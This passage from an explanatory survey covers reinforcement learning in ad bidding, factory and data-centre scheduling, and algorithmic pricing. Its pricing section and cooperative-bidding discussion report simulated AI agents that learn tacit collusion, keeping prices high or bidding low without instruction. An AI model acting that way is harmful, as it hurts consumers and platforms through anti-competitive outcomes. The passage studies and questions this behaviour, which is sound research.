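If a policy is trained on a fixed log that contains no bids near \$1.40, the critic's estimate for such a bid is a guess. If the guess is too high, the policy will move toward that bid. Trying the bid would reveal the error, but training on a fixed log doesn't allow that.

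Meta used *conservative Q-learning*, which adds a penalty to the critic's usual training error:

$$\lambda\left(\log\sum_{b}e^{Q(s,b)}-\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\text{log}}\left[Q(s,b)\right]\right).$$

The first term sums over possible bids $b$ and is close to the highest estimate among them. The second is the average estimate for the bids that the logging policy makes. Suppose the critic values the tested \$1.00 bid at 10 and the untested \$1.40 bid at 12. Training to reduce the penalty pushes the 12 down and the 10 up equally. The recorded results keep the estimate for the \$1.00 bid near 10, because raising it would make the critic's predictions of those results worse. No data support the estimate for the \$1.40 bid, so it falls until that bid no longer looks attractive. The method will also lower the estimate for an untested bid that really is better.

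The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the program is. In Meta's simulator, training was unstable and performance changed abruptly when the weight was too small. With a weight of 1.0, the policy barely moved from the original. With 0.1, it improved by more than 0.5% after 400,000 training steps and stayed there. This steadiness mattered because Meta could judge a real policy only through a slow and expensive live test, so it needed to know that any version from late in training would probably be an improvement.

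In two live tests, the new numbers raised a proxy for the total value advertisers received by 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.30%) and 0.16% (0.03% to 0.27%). Revenue rose too. Each test lasted a week and covered about 50 billion impressions. The second was a *back-test*, in which Meta launched the new numbers and then put a comparison group back on the old ones. The gains are about a third of the simulated one, although the two measures differ. Rawat attributes their small size to the quality of the existing formula.

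### Alibaba sets one number an hour

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018) worked on bidding for ads in Alibaba's product search, where the existing method set a bid for each keyword. They measured purchases per unit of cost while holding cost fixed.

An agent that learned from individual auctions raised this measure by 250% on the day of logs it trained on but lowered it by 10% on a different day, because it had learned details that did not recur. Hourly totals are much more regular, with few auctions before dawn and many purchases around 8 p.m. The researchers therefore built an agent that acts once an hour. It sees the hour, the remaining budget and totals such as clicks and spending, then picks one of 100 multiples. Each bid is the chosen multiple times the predicted chance of a purchase.

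They trained it with DQN in a simulator that reran recorded auctions with different bids. This was possible because Alibaba had recorded every advertiser's bids, though the simulator still had to predict some purchases. The hourly agent gained 120% on the training day and 99% on the other day.

In a live test on ten advertisements with separate keywords, the gain was 35.04%, about a third of the offline figure. Individual results ranged from a 10% loss to a 65% gain. In the next test, which covered 1,000 competing advertisements on one day in February 2018, the same method gained only 6.29%. When the researchers gave each agent a reward that also counted the results of all the others, the gain rose to 13.01%.

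The paper gives no margins of error, and the ten advertisements may have differed from the thousand in other ways. Zhao and colleagues suggest that competition may have caused the drop. The rise from 6.29% to 13.01% is better evidence, because both methods ran on the same thousand advertisements.

### Two bidders with the same idea

Suppose two shops each spend \$10 a day on clicks. Morning clicks are plentiful, and each costs \$1 and brings \$4 of purchases. There are only ten evening clicks, but each brings \$10 of purchases, and other advertisers bid \$1 for each. Under the old rule, both shops spend their whole budgets in the morning, and each sells \$40 of goods.

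If only the first shop gets a learning agent, it waits for the evening, buys all ten clicks at \$1 and sells \$100 of goods, a gain of 150%. If both shops get one, both agents wait, and their competing bids raise the price to \$2. Each shop then gets five clicks and sells \$50 of goods, a gain of only 25%. Neither agent would do better by going back to the morning, where it would sell \$40.

A shared reward changes this. If one agent returns to the morning, the two shops together sell \$140 of goods instead of \$100 for the same \$20, which is 75% more than under the old rule. An agent rewarded for its own sales plus the total will make that move.

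However, the shop that moves sells \$40 instead of \$50, so its agent is using part of its budget for a rival's benefit. The platform can also lose revenue. If the shops did not have to spend their whole budgets, both agents could bid barely above \$1 in the evening and take five clicks each, and the platform would earn about \$10 from those clicks instead of \$20. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search* (2021) reports that earlier cooperative methods failed to rule out this kind of collusion on very low bids, and it adds a constraint that protects the platform's revenue. *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (2021) describes a method that mixes cooperation with competition, so that a platform can balance each advertiser's results against overall performance. According to the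 paper, this cooperation inevitably reduces the platform's revenue.

### When half the market switches

Competition also distorts tests, much as shared drivers did at DiDi. *PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, simulated 48 advertisers who either all used the same bidding method or were split evenly between two. The standard method was the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next bidding adjustment from the sequence so far and a target result. The table shows average conversions (sales or other results that advertisers want). The last column is calculated from the paper's averages.

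| Method | Everyone uses it | Half use it: users | Half use it: everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 347.8 | | |
| GAVE | 334.5 | 355.7 | 304.4 |
| BidFlow | 358.9 | 346.9 | 349.0 |

If a company assigned GAVE to half its advertisers, they would get 17% more conversions than the rest. If it then assigned GAVE to everyone, conversions would fall 4% below the original level, even though advertisers would spend all of their budgets instead of 96%. A test on half the advertisers would instead underrate BidFlow, which the researchers developed. Its users did slightly worse than the others in the mixed market, but conversions rose by 3% when everyone used it. Advertisers then spent only 88% of their budgets, which helps them but reduces the platform's revenue. To limit collective low bidding, the benchmark sets a minimum price for each impression at 80% of the lowest winning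 price in the original data.

These figures come from one simulated market. Kuaishou also compared BidFlow with a heavily tuned Decision Transformer for 13 days on two isolated thirds of its live traffic. BidFlow raised target cost, which the company uses to measure conversions, by 0.68%. Kuaishou has since adopted BidFlow fully for advertisements in live streams.

### Small levers and fallbacks

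Companies are cautious with bidding because a bad day loses far more than a good day earns. If a new policy improves performance by 0.17%, one day with a 30% loss cancels about 176 days of gains. Most of the systems companies have described therefore let the learning program change very little.

At Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, the program adjusts each campaign's existing bid controller once a day instead of setting bids itself. It can raise, lower or keep each of two constants in the controller, which gives nine choices. It tries these choices at random on a separate slice of each campaign's budget, with its own users, so exploration can't use up the rest of the money. The discount factor is zero, which makes this a contextual bandit rather than a full sequential problem. A hand-written rule handles the longer term by giving less weight to cost and more to spending as a campaign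 nears its end, when leftover budget becomes useless.

In a seven-day test, cost per click fell by 0.25% and revenue did not change. Earlier estimates from importance weighting on held-out logs were falls of 3.02% on days before a campaign's last day and 0.34% for a group of campaigns in their final week. Over the two months after launch, cost per click was lower than in a comparison group, by 0.98% for campaigns with at least a week left and 0.72% for campaigns with less time left. Zhou and colleagues did not test these differences for significance because the comparison group was so small.

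Another Kuaishou system gives a learning program more freedom, but only to choose among bidding methods that engineers have already tested. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) say in *HOBA* that free exploration in live auctions can exhaust a budget within minutes. A language model sets bid limits every hour, and every two minutes the learning program picks one of several established bidders, including a feedback controller and policies trained on logs, to bid within those limits. If the language model's output is invalid, the system retries up to three times and then returns to the last valid settings. The learning program also has to correct for bidders that look better than they are because they were used mostly in easy hours. In a large live test, target cost rose by 3.6%.

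Taobao gives a network much more control by letting it plan a campaign's whole course of spending. Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, trained a second network to score these plans and used the scores to improve the first. Two constraints keep the plans close to good ones in the logs. In 19-day live tests, each with 6,000 advertisers, the system raised the value of sales by 3.0% to 3.4% compared with four earlier learned methods, and spending changed by less than 2%.

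In eight-day live tests, the two constraints raised sales by 1.1% and 1.8% respectively. Without them, the network produced plans that spent too much, left money unused or showed total spending falling over time, which is impossible. The same problem had appeared in Meta's simulator when the penalty was too small.

Too much caution can also limit improvement. At Meta's highest penalty, the policy barely changed. Korenkevych and colleagues point out that tuning a formula can only produce rules of the same form, and that learning from logs is reliable only for policies close to the one that produced them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that having only nine choices reduces precision and range. A finer set of choices might do better, but it would require wider exploration, more safeguards and more reliable offline tests.

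## Scheduling jobs on machines: test problems, factories and Google's data centres

Meta and Pinterest let a learning program adjust bidding rules that already worked. Factories also run on simple rules, which pick the next job whenever a machine becomes free, and researchers have tried to learn better ones. Most start with the *job-shop problem*, where, as with the lost-sales problem, they can compare a learned rule with the exact optimum on small cases.

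Each job in a job shop is a list of operations in a fixed order, and each operation needs a particular machine for a known time. A machine handles one operation at a time and can't interrupt it once it starts. The aim is to minimize the *makespan*, the time when the last job finishes.

Suppose job 1 needs machine A for 3 hours and then machine B for 1, and job 2 needs A for 4 hours and then B for 6. If A does job 1 first, it finishes that job at hour 3 and job 2 at hour 7, and B then works on job 2 until hour 13. If A does job 2 first, B can start on it at hour 4 and finish at hour 10. B then does job 1, which has been waiting since hour 7, and finishes at hour 11. The second order saves two hours because B starts its long operation sooner.

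The possible orders for two jobs are easy to check by hand, but ten jobs on ten machines allow up to $(10!)^{10}$ combinations of orders, or about $4\times10^{65}$. No known method solves every large case quickly.

### Learning a dispatching rule

A *dispatching rule* gives each waiting operation a priority and starts the one with the highest. The common rule "shortest processing time first" picks the wrong job in the example. In *Learning to Dispatch for Job Shop Scheduling via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Song and colleagues trained a neural network to compute the priorities instead.

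The state is a graph with one node per operation. Arrows link each operation to the next one in its job, and every decision adds arrows that record the order on a machine. Each node carries two numbers, one showing whether the program has already scheduled the operation and the other giving the earliest time it could finish with no further waiting for machines. A *graph neural network* updates each node twice by combining its numbers with those of its neighbors. A second small network then scores every operation that is ready to schedule. All nodes share the same weights, so a network trained on small problems can also schedule large ones.

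Let $H_t$ be the latest of the finishing times in the graph after $t$ decisions. The reward for each decision is $H_t-H_{t+1}$. With a discount factor of 1, the rewards add up to

$$H_0-C_{\max},$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the makespan. $H_0$ is fixed by the problem, so the largest total reward goes with the shortest schedule. In the example $H_0$ is 10, since job 2 takes ten hours even without waiting. Putting job 1 first on machine A leaves this figure at 10 and earns a reward of 0. Scheduling job 2 next on A raises it to 13, for a reward of −3. The penalty arrives one decision after the mistake, so the network has to learn to trace it back.

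Zhang and colleagues trained the network with PPO and compared it with four hand-made rules. They also ran OR-Tools, Google's free optimization software, for up to an hour per problem. It uses constraint programming, which searches through possible schedules while ruling out choices that can't lead to a better one. The solver either proves that a schedule is optimal or returns the best one it has found when time runs out. The table shows how much longer the rules' schedules were than the solver's, averaged over 100 random problems of each size.

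| Jobs × machines | Learned rule | Best hand-made rule | Problems the solver proved optimal | Learned rule's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 17.7% | 24.0% | 100% | 0.06 s |
| 10 × 10 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 100% | 0.18 s |
| 15 × 15 | 26.7% | 42.6% | 99% | 0.44 s |
| 20 × 20 | 29.0% | 45.5% | 4% | 0.93 s |
| 30 × 20 | 29.2% | 44.7% | 12% | 1.8 s |
| 50 × 20 | 22.1% | 33.7% | 48% | 4.9 s |
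| 100 × 20 | 9.4% | 14.7% | 2% | 28.6 s |

The learned rule beat the hand-made ones at every size, including the last two, where the network had trained only on problems with 30 jobs. A factory that needs an instant answer would gain by switching to it, but one that can wait an hour would do much better with the solver. The paper doesn't report what the solver had found after one or two seconds, which would matter to a factory that needs a schedule quickly.

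The gap in the last row is small partly because it is measured against the solver's one-hour schedules rather than the best possible ones. On ten well-known problems of the same size, published by Éric Taillard in 1993, the optimum is known, and the learned rule's schedules were 13.6% longer. If the two sets of problems are equally hard, the solver's schedules were themselves about 4% longer than the best possible.

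### Baselines, time limits and size

Later papers often measure progress against dispatching rules. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists makespans for 17 standard problems with 10 or 20 jobs. By these figures, schedules from its two main networks were on average about 17% longer than the best known, compared with 27% for the shortest-processing-time rule. Seven of the problems have ten jobs and ten machines, a size at which the solver had found the optimum every time in 2020. On those, the networks' schedules were still 14% and 16% longer than the best known. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026), which uses a learned policy to direct simpler rules, lists other learned models and dispatching rules as its competitors on Taillard's problems, but no solver.

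In their review *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude that the evidence doesn't support a like-for-like ranking of learning and optimization. The review's literature search now runs to August 2026. One reason for their conclusion is that a network's computing time usually leaves out checking and repairing its schedule. Another is that many systems combine the two methods, much as DiDi feeds learned values into an assignment algorithm. In such systems, the solver's guarantee covers only the decisions the network left open. In the two-job example, if a network fixes job 1 as the first on machine A, a solver can correctly prove that 13 hours is optimal given that choice.

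Solvers also struggle when problems become very large. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) studied a problem with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines. Its longest job takes 522,298 time units even with no waiting, so no schedule can be shorter than that.

| Method | Time and computing power | Above the lower bound |
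|---|---|---|
| CP-SAT (the solver in OR-Tools) | 10 minutes, laptop | 6.14% |
| CP Optimizer (commercial) | 30 minutes, 16 cores | 3.97% |
| OptalCP (commercial) | 10 minutes, laptop | 3.41% |
| Hexaly (commercial) | 30 minutes, 16 cores | 3.31% |
| OptalCP | 3 hours, 16 parallel workers | 2.06% |
| Program written by an AI agent | 10 minutes, 1 core | 0.90% |
| The same program | 30 minutes, 16 cores | 0.62% |

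The results in these rows come from different computers, although Albrecht and colleagues ran CP Optimizer, Hexaly and the AI-written program on the same workstation. The solvers' ranking depends on the time limit. Hexaly given 30 minutes and 16 cores beats OptalCP given ten minutes on a laptop, but loses to OptalCP given three hours.

The program in the last two rows is search software written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and did not come from reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the agent the problem and up to five hours to find a better schedule. Its first four programs barely improved on a crude starting schedule. The fifth used an odd feature of this problem: the machines stand idle about 90% of the time, while the jobs hardly ever wait. The program sets a target makespan and works out how late each operation can start. A job that needs 500 hours, with a target of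 520, can fall at most 20 hours behind, so each of its operations has a 20-hour window. The program shifts operations within their windows until no two overlap on a machine, then lowers the target and tries again. The session took 102 minutes and cost about \$10.

The program, unchanged, also beat the best published schedules on nine similar problems. However, the commercial solvers ran standard models with default settings, while the agent had designed its program for this type of problem. On one set of problems where robots carry parts between machines, CP Optimizer did better than the agent's program. Results also varied between sessions. On a problem with 100 jobs and 20 machines, where some operations can run on more than one machine, twelve sessions produced makespans from 404 to 479, and only two beat the best known value of 412. A company that ran one session would probably have got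 a worse schedule than the published one.

So a learned dispatching rule has to compete with general solvers, and now with custom search programs that cost very little to write. Its remaining advantage is speed, which matters most where plans soon become outdated.

### Simulated chip factories

In the test problems, processing times are fixed and machines never break down. In a semiconductor plant, or fab, silicon wafers pass through hundreds of steps on more than a thousand machines, return to the same machines many times, and wait when one fails. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, argue that even if a solver could plan a whole fab in a few hours, the plan would be out of date within minutes. Fabs therefore mostly use dispatching rules, and any solvers they use are typically for bottlenecks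 such as lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns.

The team, which includes researchers from the chipmaker Infineon, tested learned dispatching in three simulated fabs. Two are public models, Minifab with five machines and SMT2020 with over a thousand machines and ten products. The third simulates a real plant of similar size to SMT2020 that makes more than ten times as many products. In that plant, a machine can often do only some of its group's operations, a restriction that SMT2020 leaves out.

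PPO improved only Minifab. In the larger fabs, a decision's effect may take weeks to show, and by then it is hard to separate from the effects of thousands of other decisions. The researchers did better with *evolution strategies*, which don't try to work out the effect of each decision. The method creates many slightly different copies of a network, runs each through several weeks of simulated production, and gives each copy one score at the end. It then averages the best copies to start the next round. The networks have to be small because the method works poorly with large numbers of weights.

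In the two public models, evolution strategies reduced tardiness, the total time by which wafers miss their due dates, by more than 10%. In the simulated real plant, they reduced tardiness by at most 4% and raised throughput, the number of wafers completed, by at most 1%. A 1% gain would still be valuable, since a chip plant costs millions of dollars a week to run.

The baseline accounts for part of the difference. In Minifab, the best simple rule gives priority to wafers with the least work left and has 38.5% less tardiness than first-in-first-out. In SMT2020, the same rule has about 27 times the tardiness of first-in-first-out, so a researcher who used it as the baseline there could report a huge improvement with almost any policy. Stöckermann and colleagues chose a strong rule for each public model, but the real plant's engineers had already tuned separate combinations of rules for each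 group of machines, and these were the hardest to beat.

Breakdowns and changes in the product mix reduced the gains further. The researchers trained the policy on two mixes and two random patterns of breakdowns, then tested it on others. The policy kept part of its gain, but in at least one scenario it was slightly worse than the existing rules on every measure. They write that testing in a real plant still needs careful planning.

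Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, returned to value-based methods and changed how they assign credit. Ordinary Q-learning compares the state before a decision with the state at the next decision. In a fab, the next decision may concern an unrelated machine. The researchers, from the Politecnico di Milano and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, instead follow each operation $e$ from its start to its finish and compute

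$$\delta_e=Q(s_e,a_e)-r_e-\gamma V(s'_e),$$

where $r_e$ rewards short processing and little idle time, and $s'_e$ is the state when that operation ends. Training then looks at all the operations $G$ that start in a stretch of time and shrinks

$$\left(\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{e\in G}\delta_e-r_G\right)^2,$$

where $r_G$ measures how output and machine use changed across the whole fab. Operations that overlap therefore share the credit for a good week.

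They trained on 21 scenarios from a real plant and tested on ten later ones. In one experiment, the agents learned only from stored data, without the fab-wide term. The best agent raised throughput by 18.0% (±5.3 points) over first-in-first-out. The shortest-processing-time rule raised it by 13.9%, so the learned policy was only about 3.6% better than that simple rule, and the margins of error overlap. The comparison doesn't include rules tuned by a plant's engineers.

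Conservative Q-learning, the cautious method Meta used for bidding, did no better here than a version without the caution. This is probably because the stored data came from a simulator that chose wafers at random, which leaves few kinds of decisions untried. A real fab couldn't collect data this way, because random choices cut throughput by 21%. Its logs would record decisions made by its usual rules, so caution might matter more.

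Both studies tested their methods only in simulation. So did the earlier *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023), whose method beat the usual hierarchy of dispatching rules. These results support a live trial, but they can't show how much of any gain would remain in one. The same is true of *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026), which found that PPO was the most reliable method on a simulated coating line with breakdowns. That project has not yet compared its policy with human schedulers in real production.

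### Factories that used a learned scheduler

A few factories outside the chip industry have used learned schedulers. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) describes a pilot in a factory that makes door headers for elevators. The learned policy assigned workpieces to two production lines and set the order of the robots' movements. It kept both lines busy at least 98% of the time, whereas under the existing rules the second line had been idle a third of the time.

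The pilot covered one order of five workpieces. If five equal pieces are split three and two, the second line is idle for a third of the time, which matches the idle time under the old rules. An order of six, which splits evenly, might have left much less to improve. The pilot shows that the software can run real machines safely enough for a trial, but it gives little evidence of the gain over a month.

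*Lenovo Schedules Laptop Manufacturing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the company replaced manual scheduling at its biggest laptop factory, which has 43 assembly lines, with a program that balances output, the cost of switching a line between products, and orders filled. A *mask* removes any choice that would break a production constraint before the network picks one, so training doesn't waste time on impossible schedules. The backlog of orders fell by 20%, the fulfillment rate rose by 23%, and scheduling took 30 minutes instead of six hours.

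This is the strongest evidence of factory use among these cases, but the system was compared with people who needed six hours to make a plan. A constraint solver might have brought much of the same benefit, and the reported results don't include one. Lenovo also credits the system with \$1.91 billion of extra revenue in 2019 and \$2.69 billion in 2020. Demand for laptops jumped in 2020 when people began working from home, so it is hard to know how much of that year's figure came from scheduling.

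### Google's seven-line formula

Google faces a related problem in its data centers, where software called Borg assigns computing jobs to machines. Fitting the jobs onto machines is harder than ordering them. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are free, which leaves those processors *stranded*.

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *AlphaEvolve* describes how the company improved this step with a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program, and an automatic test scores each version. The starting point was the scoring formula Borg already used. The test was a simulator built from past workloads. The winning program is seven lines long. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processors that a job would use, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

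$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and Borg prefers machines with higher scores, alongside its other objectives.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory. One machine has 4 cores and 16 GB free, so $c$ and $m$ are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 20 cores and 10 GB free, so $c$ is 0.1, $m$ is 0.8 and the score is about −9. Borg would favor the first machine. On the second, the job would leave 18 cores but only 2 GB of memory free, so most of those cores would probably be stranded. The two ratios in the formula penalize this kind of imbalance.

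The formula beat the existing one on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google then applied it to all its data centres. Measurements after the launch agreed with the simulator and showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The paper doesn't explain how Google separated the formula's effect from the effects of other changes in its data centres.

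Google considered deep reinforcement learning for the task but chose the short program. According to the paper, the program performed better and was easier to read, debug, predict and deploy. The paper gives no results for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was or how much effort went into tuning the policy. The practical reasons are easier to accept. If a job lands on an unexpected machine, an engineer can work out the score by hand, and a bad update to such a system could disrupt much of Google at once. Borg also limits the damage a poor formula could do, because it uses the formula only to rank machines it has already found able to run the job.

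This formula uses information about only one job and one machine at a time, so it can't keep space free for large jobs that usually arrive later in the day. A learned policy could in principle do so, but Google has published nothing that shows whether planning ahead would recover more than 0.7%.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced in May that the formula had been in production for over a year. Its update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure, with new uses in chip design, data storage and cache management, but gives no new figure for job scheduling.

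## Simulated sellers that learn to keep prices high

Unlike machines receiving a schedule, sellers in a market react to each other's prices. The field tests of learned prices at Tmall and the hotel chain changed one company's prices and treated its rivals' behavior as given. When several sellers use learning programs, each program becomes part of the environment that the others learn from. Economists have studied this case mostly in simulation, where they can calculate the competitive price and measure how far above it the programs' prices end up. They are concerned about *tacit collusion*, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

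### Two sellers and fifteen prices

In the best-known experiment, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products. Both set their prices at the same moment in each period, and each unit costs 1 to make. At prices $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first seller's sales are

$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1},$$

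and its profit is $(p_1-1)\,q_1$. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. The competitive price is about 1.47. If both sellers charge it, neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price.

Each seller is a Q-learning program that chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program's table covers 225 states and has 3,375 entries. The discount factor is 0.95. The programs have no access to the demand formula and can't exchange messages. They choose prices at random at first. In the setting that the paper examines most closely, the share of random choices falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. A session ends when neither program's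 highest-valued price in any state has changed for 100,000 periods.

To compare results, Calvano and colleagues use a *profit-gain index*:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{learned profit}-\text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit}-\text{competitive profit}}.$$

In this market each seller earns about 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. If the programs learn to earn 0.32 each, the index is $(0.32-0.22)/(0.34-0.22)=0.83$, which means they capture 83% of the extra profit a monopolist could earn.

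The researchers tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, running 1,000 sessions of each, and the average index was between 70% and 90%. Prices almost always ended up above the competitive level and rarely reached the monopoly level. The index was 85% in the main setting, but fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It was still 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. It fell below 60% when a rival entered and left the market at random.

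### The forced price cut

High profits don't explain why neither seller undercuts the other. The programs may have learned that a price cut will start a price war, or they may have failed to learn that undercutting would earn more. Economists usually call only the first case collusion. To tell the two apart, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one seller to cut its price for one period, and then let both programs continue using the strategies they had learned.

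In a typical case, both sellers charge 1.78 and each earns 0.323 per period under the demand formula. If one cuts its price to 1.60 while the other stays at 1.78, it earns about 0.355. In the next period the other seller lowers its price to about 1.54. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, so the seller that made the cut loses more than twice what it gained. The sellers then raise their prices again, and in most sessions they return to their original prices after five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the seller's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average.

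The programs also priced close to the competitive level when threats could not work. The index was 16% with a discount factor of 0.35, which makes future losses matter little, and similarly low when the programs could not remember past prices. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to collude by trial and error.

### Faster learners

Sessions in the middle of the tested range took an average of 850,000 periods, or 97 years if prices changed once an hour. A real seller would lose money on random prices for much of that time. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly common in pricing software.

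Calvano and colleagues acknowledged the problem, but pointed out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle and that companies could do much of the training in a simulator. They also expected more advanced methods to learn faster, since a neural network adjusts its estimates for similar prices together instead of one table entry at a time.

Experiments with deep reinforcement learning have confirmed part of this prediction. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment by Matthias Hettich in which DQN learned to collude faster than Q-learning but earned slightly lower final profits. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports that DQN and PPO agents both set prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that collusion can arise in a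 simpler game with only two choices, and also finds it with deep Q-learning.

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses soft actor-critic, a deep learning method that sets exact prices and learns how much to experiment in each situation. In the same market, some pairs of sellers learned to keep prices high within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly changes. The index averaged about 30% over 100 runs and ranged from 10% to 60%. Choosing prices at random from the allowed range would also produce a sizable index, because most of that range lies above the competitive price, so the 30% average is weak evidence of coordination.

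Frick also repeated the forced price cut and found that it was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. Where it was profitable, the gain was usually a few hundredths of a percent. The share of unprofitable cuts had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so this share alone doesn't show that the sellers have learned to retaliate. PPO reached an index above 80% in about 5,000 periods, but it charged a high price whatever the rival did, so a rival could undercut it without retaliation.

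The newer methods need years of hourly prices instead of a century's worth, but their collusion is less reliable because many of their high prices are not backed by a threat of retaliation.

### High prices without threats

A program can also keep its price high because it stopped experimenting too early. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and the program's table entry for that price is 6.46, the discounted value of earning 0.323 every period forever. Undercutting the rival would be worth 7.0, but its entry is only 6.2 because the program last tried it when the rival was still choosing prices at random. Once exploration stops, the program always picks the price with the higher entry, so it never finds out that 6.2 is wrong.

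Several experiments support this explanation. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied pricing programs that consider only current profit. When the programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, using the profit they would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai obtained high prices from bandit algorithms, which can't punish a rival. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes programs that reach high prices when their exploration is limited, though they store too little information to carry out a threat. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Q-learning sellers can settle permanently on high prices, and a test that looks for punishment can miss this.

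Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the difference lies in how the programs explore. A program can start with unrealistically high values in its table and mechanically move from one price to the next as each earns less than predicted. The researchers accept that high prices can then be a mistake, but maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion. Their original paper has another argument against a mechanical explanation. After a small forced price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again, which makes sense as a punishment but not as a simple drift back to a resting point.

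Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested this interpretation on 1,024 trained pairs of Q-learning sellers. When they repeated the forced cut with learning switched off, it was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, close to the original result. Then they forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The rival's price dropped in 960 pairs, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and then recovered, just as it does after a cut. A seller trying to deter undercutting has no obvious reason to lower its price when its rival raises one. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led back to the same resting prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would recover after any disturbance.

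They also used dynamic programming to calculate the most profitable reply to each frozen rival. A seller that followed it would earn 17.5% more on average. The programs had learned not to make a single cut and then return to the old strategy, but they had not learned a longer plan that takes the rival's reaction into account. This conflicts with the 2020 paper, which found an average loss of only 0.2% from not playing the best reply and concluded that there was very little room to exploit the trained programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure counts only the gain from changing a single step. Their own pairs trained for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts. In five pairs trained by the original stopping rule, the gain was 10.4%, but five pairs are too few to show how much the training method matters.

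Both sides find high prices, but they disagree about the cause, which affects how long those prices would last. If threats keep prices up, even a clever seller has no reason to lower its own. If prices stay high only because no seller experiments, a seller that found a better strategy would profit from it.

### Partners trained separately

A Go program that trains against itself can apply what it learned to any opponent, but coordinating on prices depends much more on the particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners from other sessions, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%. As the programs kept learning, the index recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

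Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, consider this recovery too slow to happen in real markets. In their test, sellers paired with strangers returned to competitive prices on average when they did no further learning. They attribute this to overfitting, because each program had adapted to the quirks of one partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in 2,000 new pairings. Their index, based on price instead of profit, fell from 0.67 between training partners to 0.13 between strangers. About 7% of the new pairs charged less than the competitive price.

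Companies normally develop their software separately, so these results suggest that accidental collusion between Q-learning programs is less likely. But Eschenbaum and colleagues found that sellers that could see only their own last price kept prices high even with new partners, because they had less information to overfit to. Design choices that look harmless at each company could therefore make collusion more robust if all companies made them.

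Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, asked whether companies would deliberately choose collusive software. Each company picks a type of pretrained program and a rule for how fast it adapts, and the two programs compete for a limited time. The researchers looked for pairs of choices from which neither company would want to switch. With equal costs, some of these stable pairs led to high prices for every type of program tested (Q-learning, a bandit method and language models). With unequal costs, collusion between Q-learning sellers was much weaker. Unequal costs reduced the index only slightly in the 2020 experiment, where both sellers had the same settings and trained together for as long as they needed.

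### Language models as sellers

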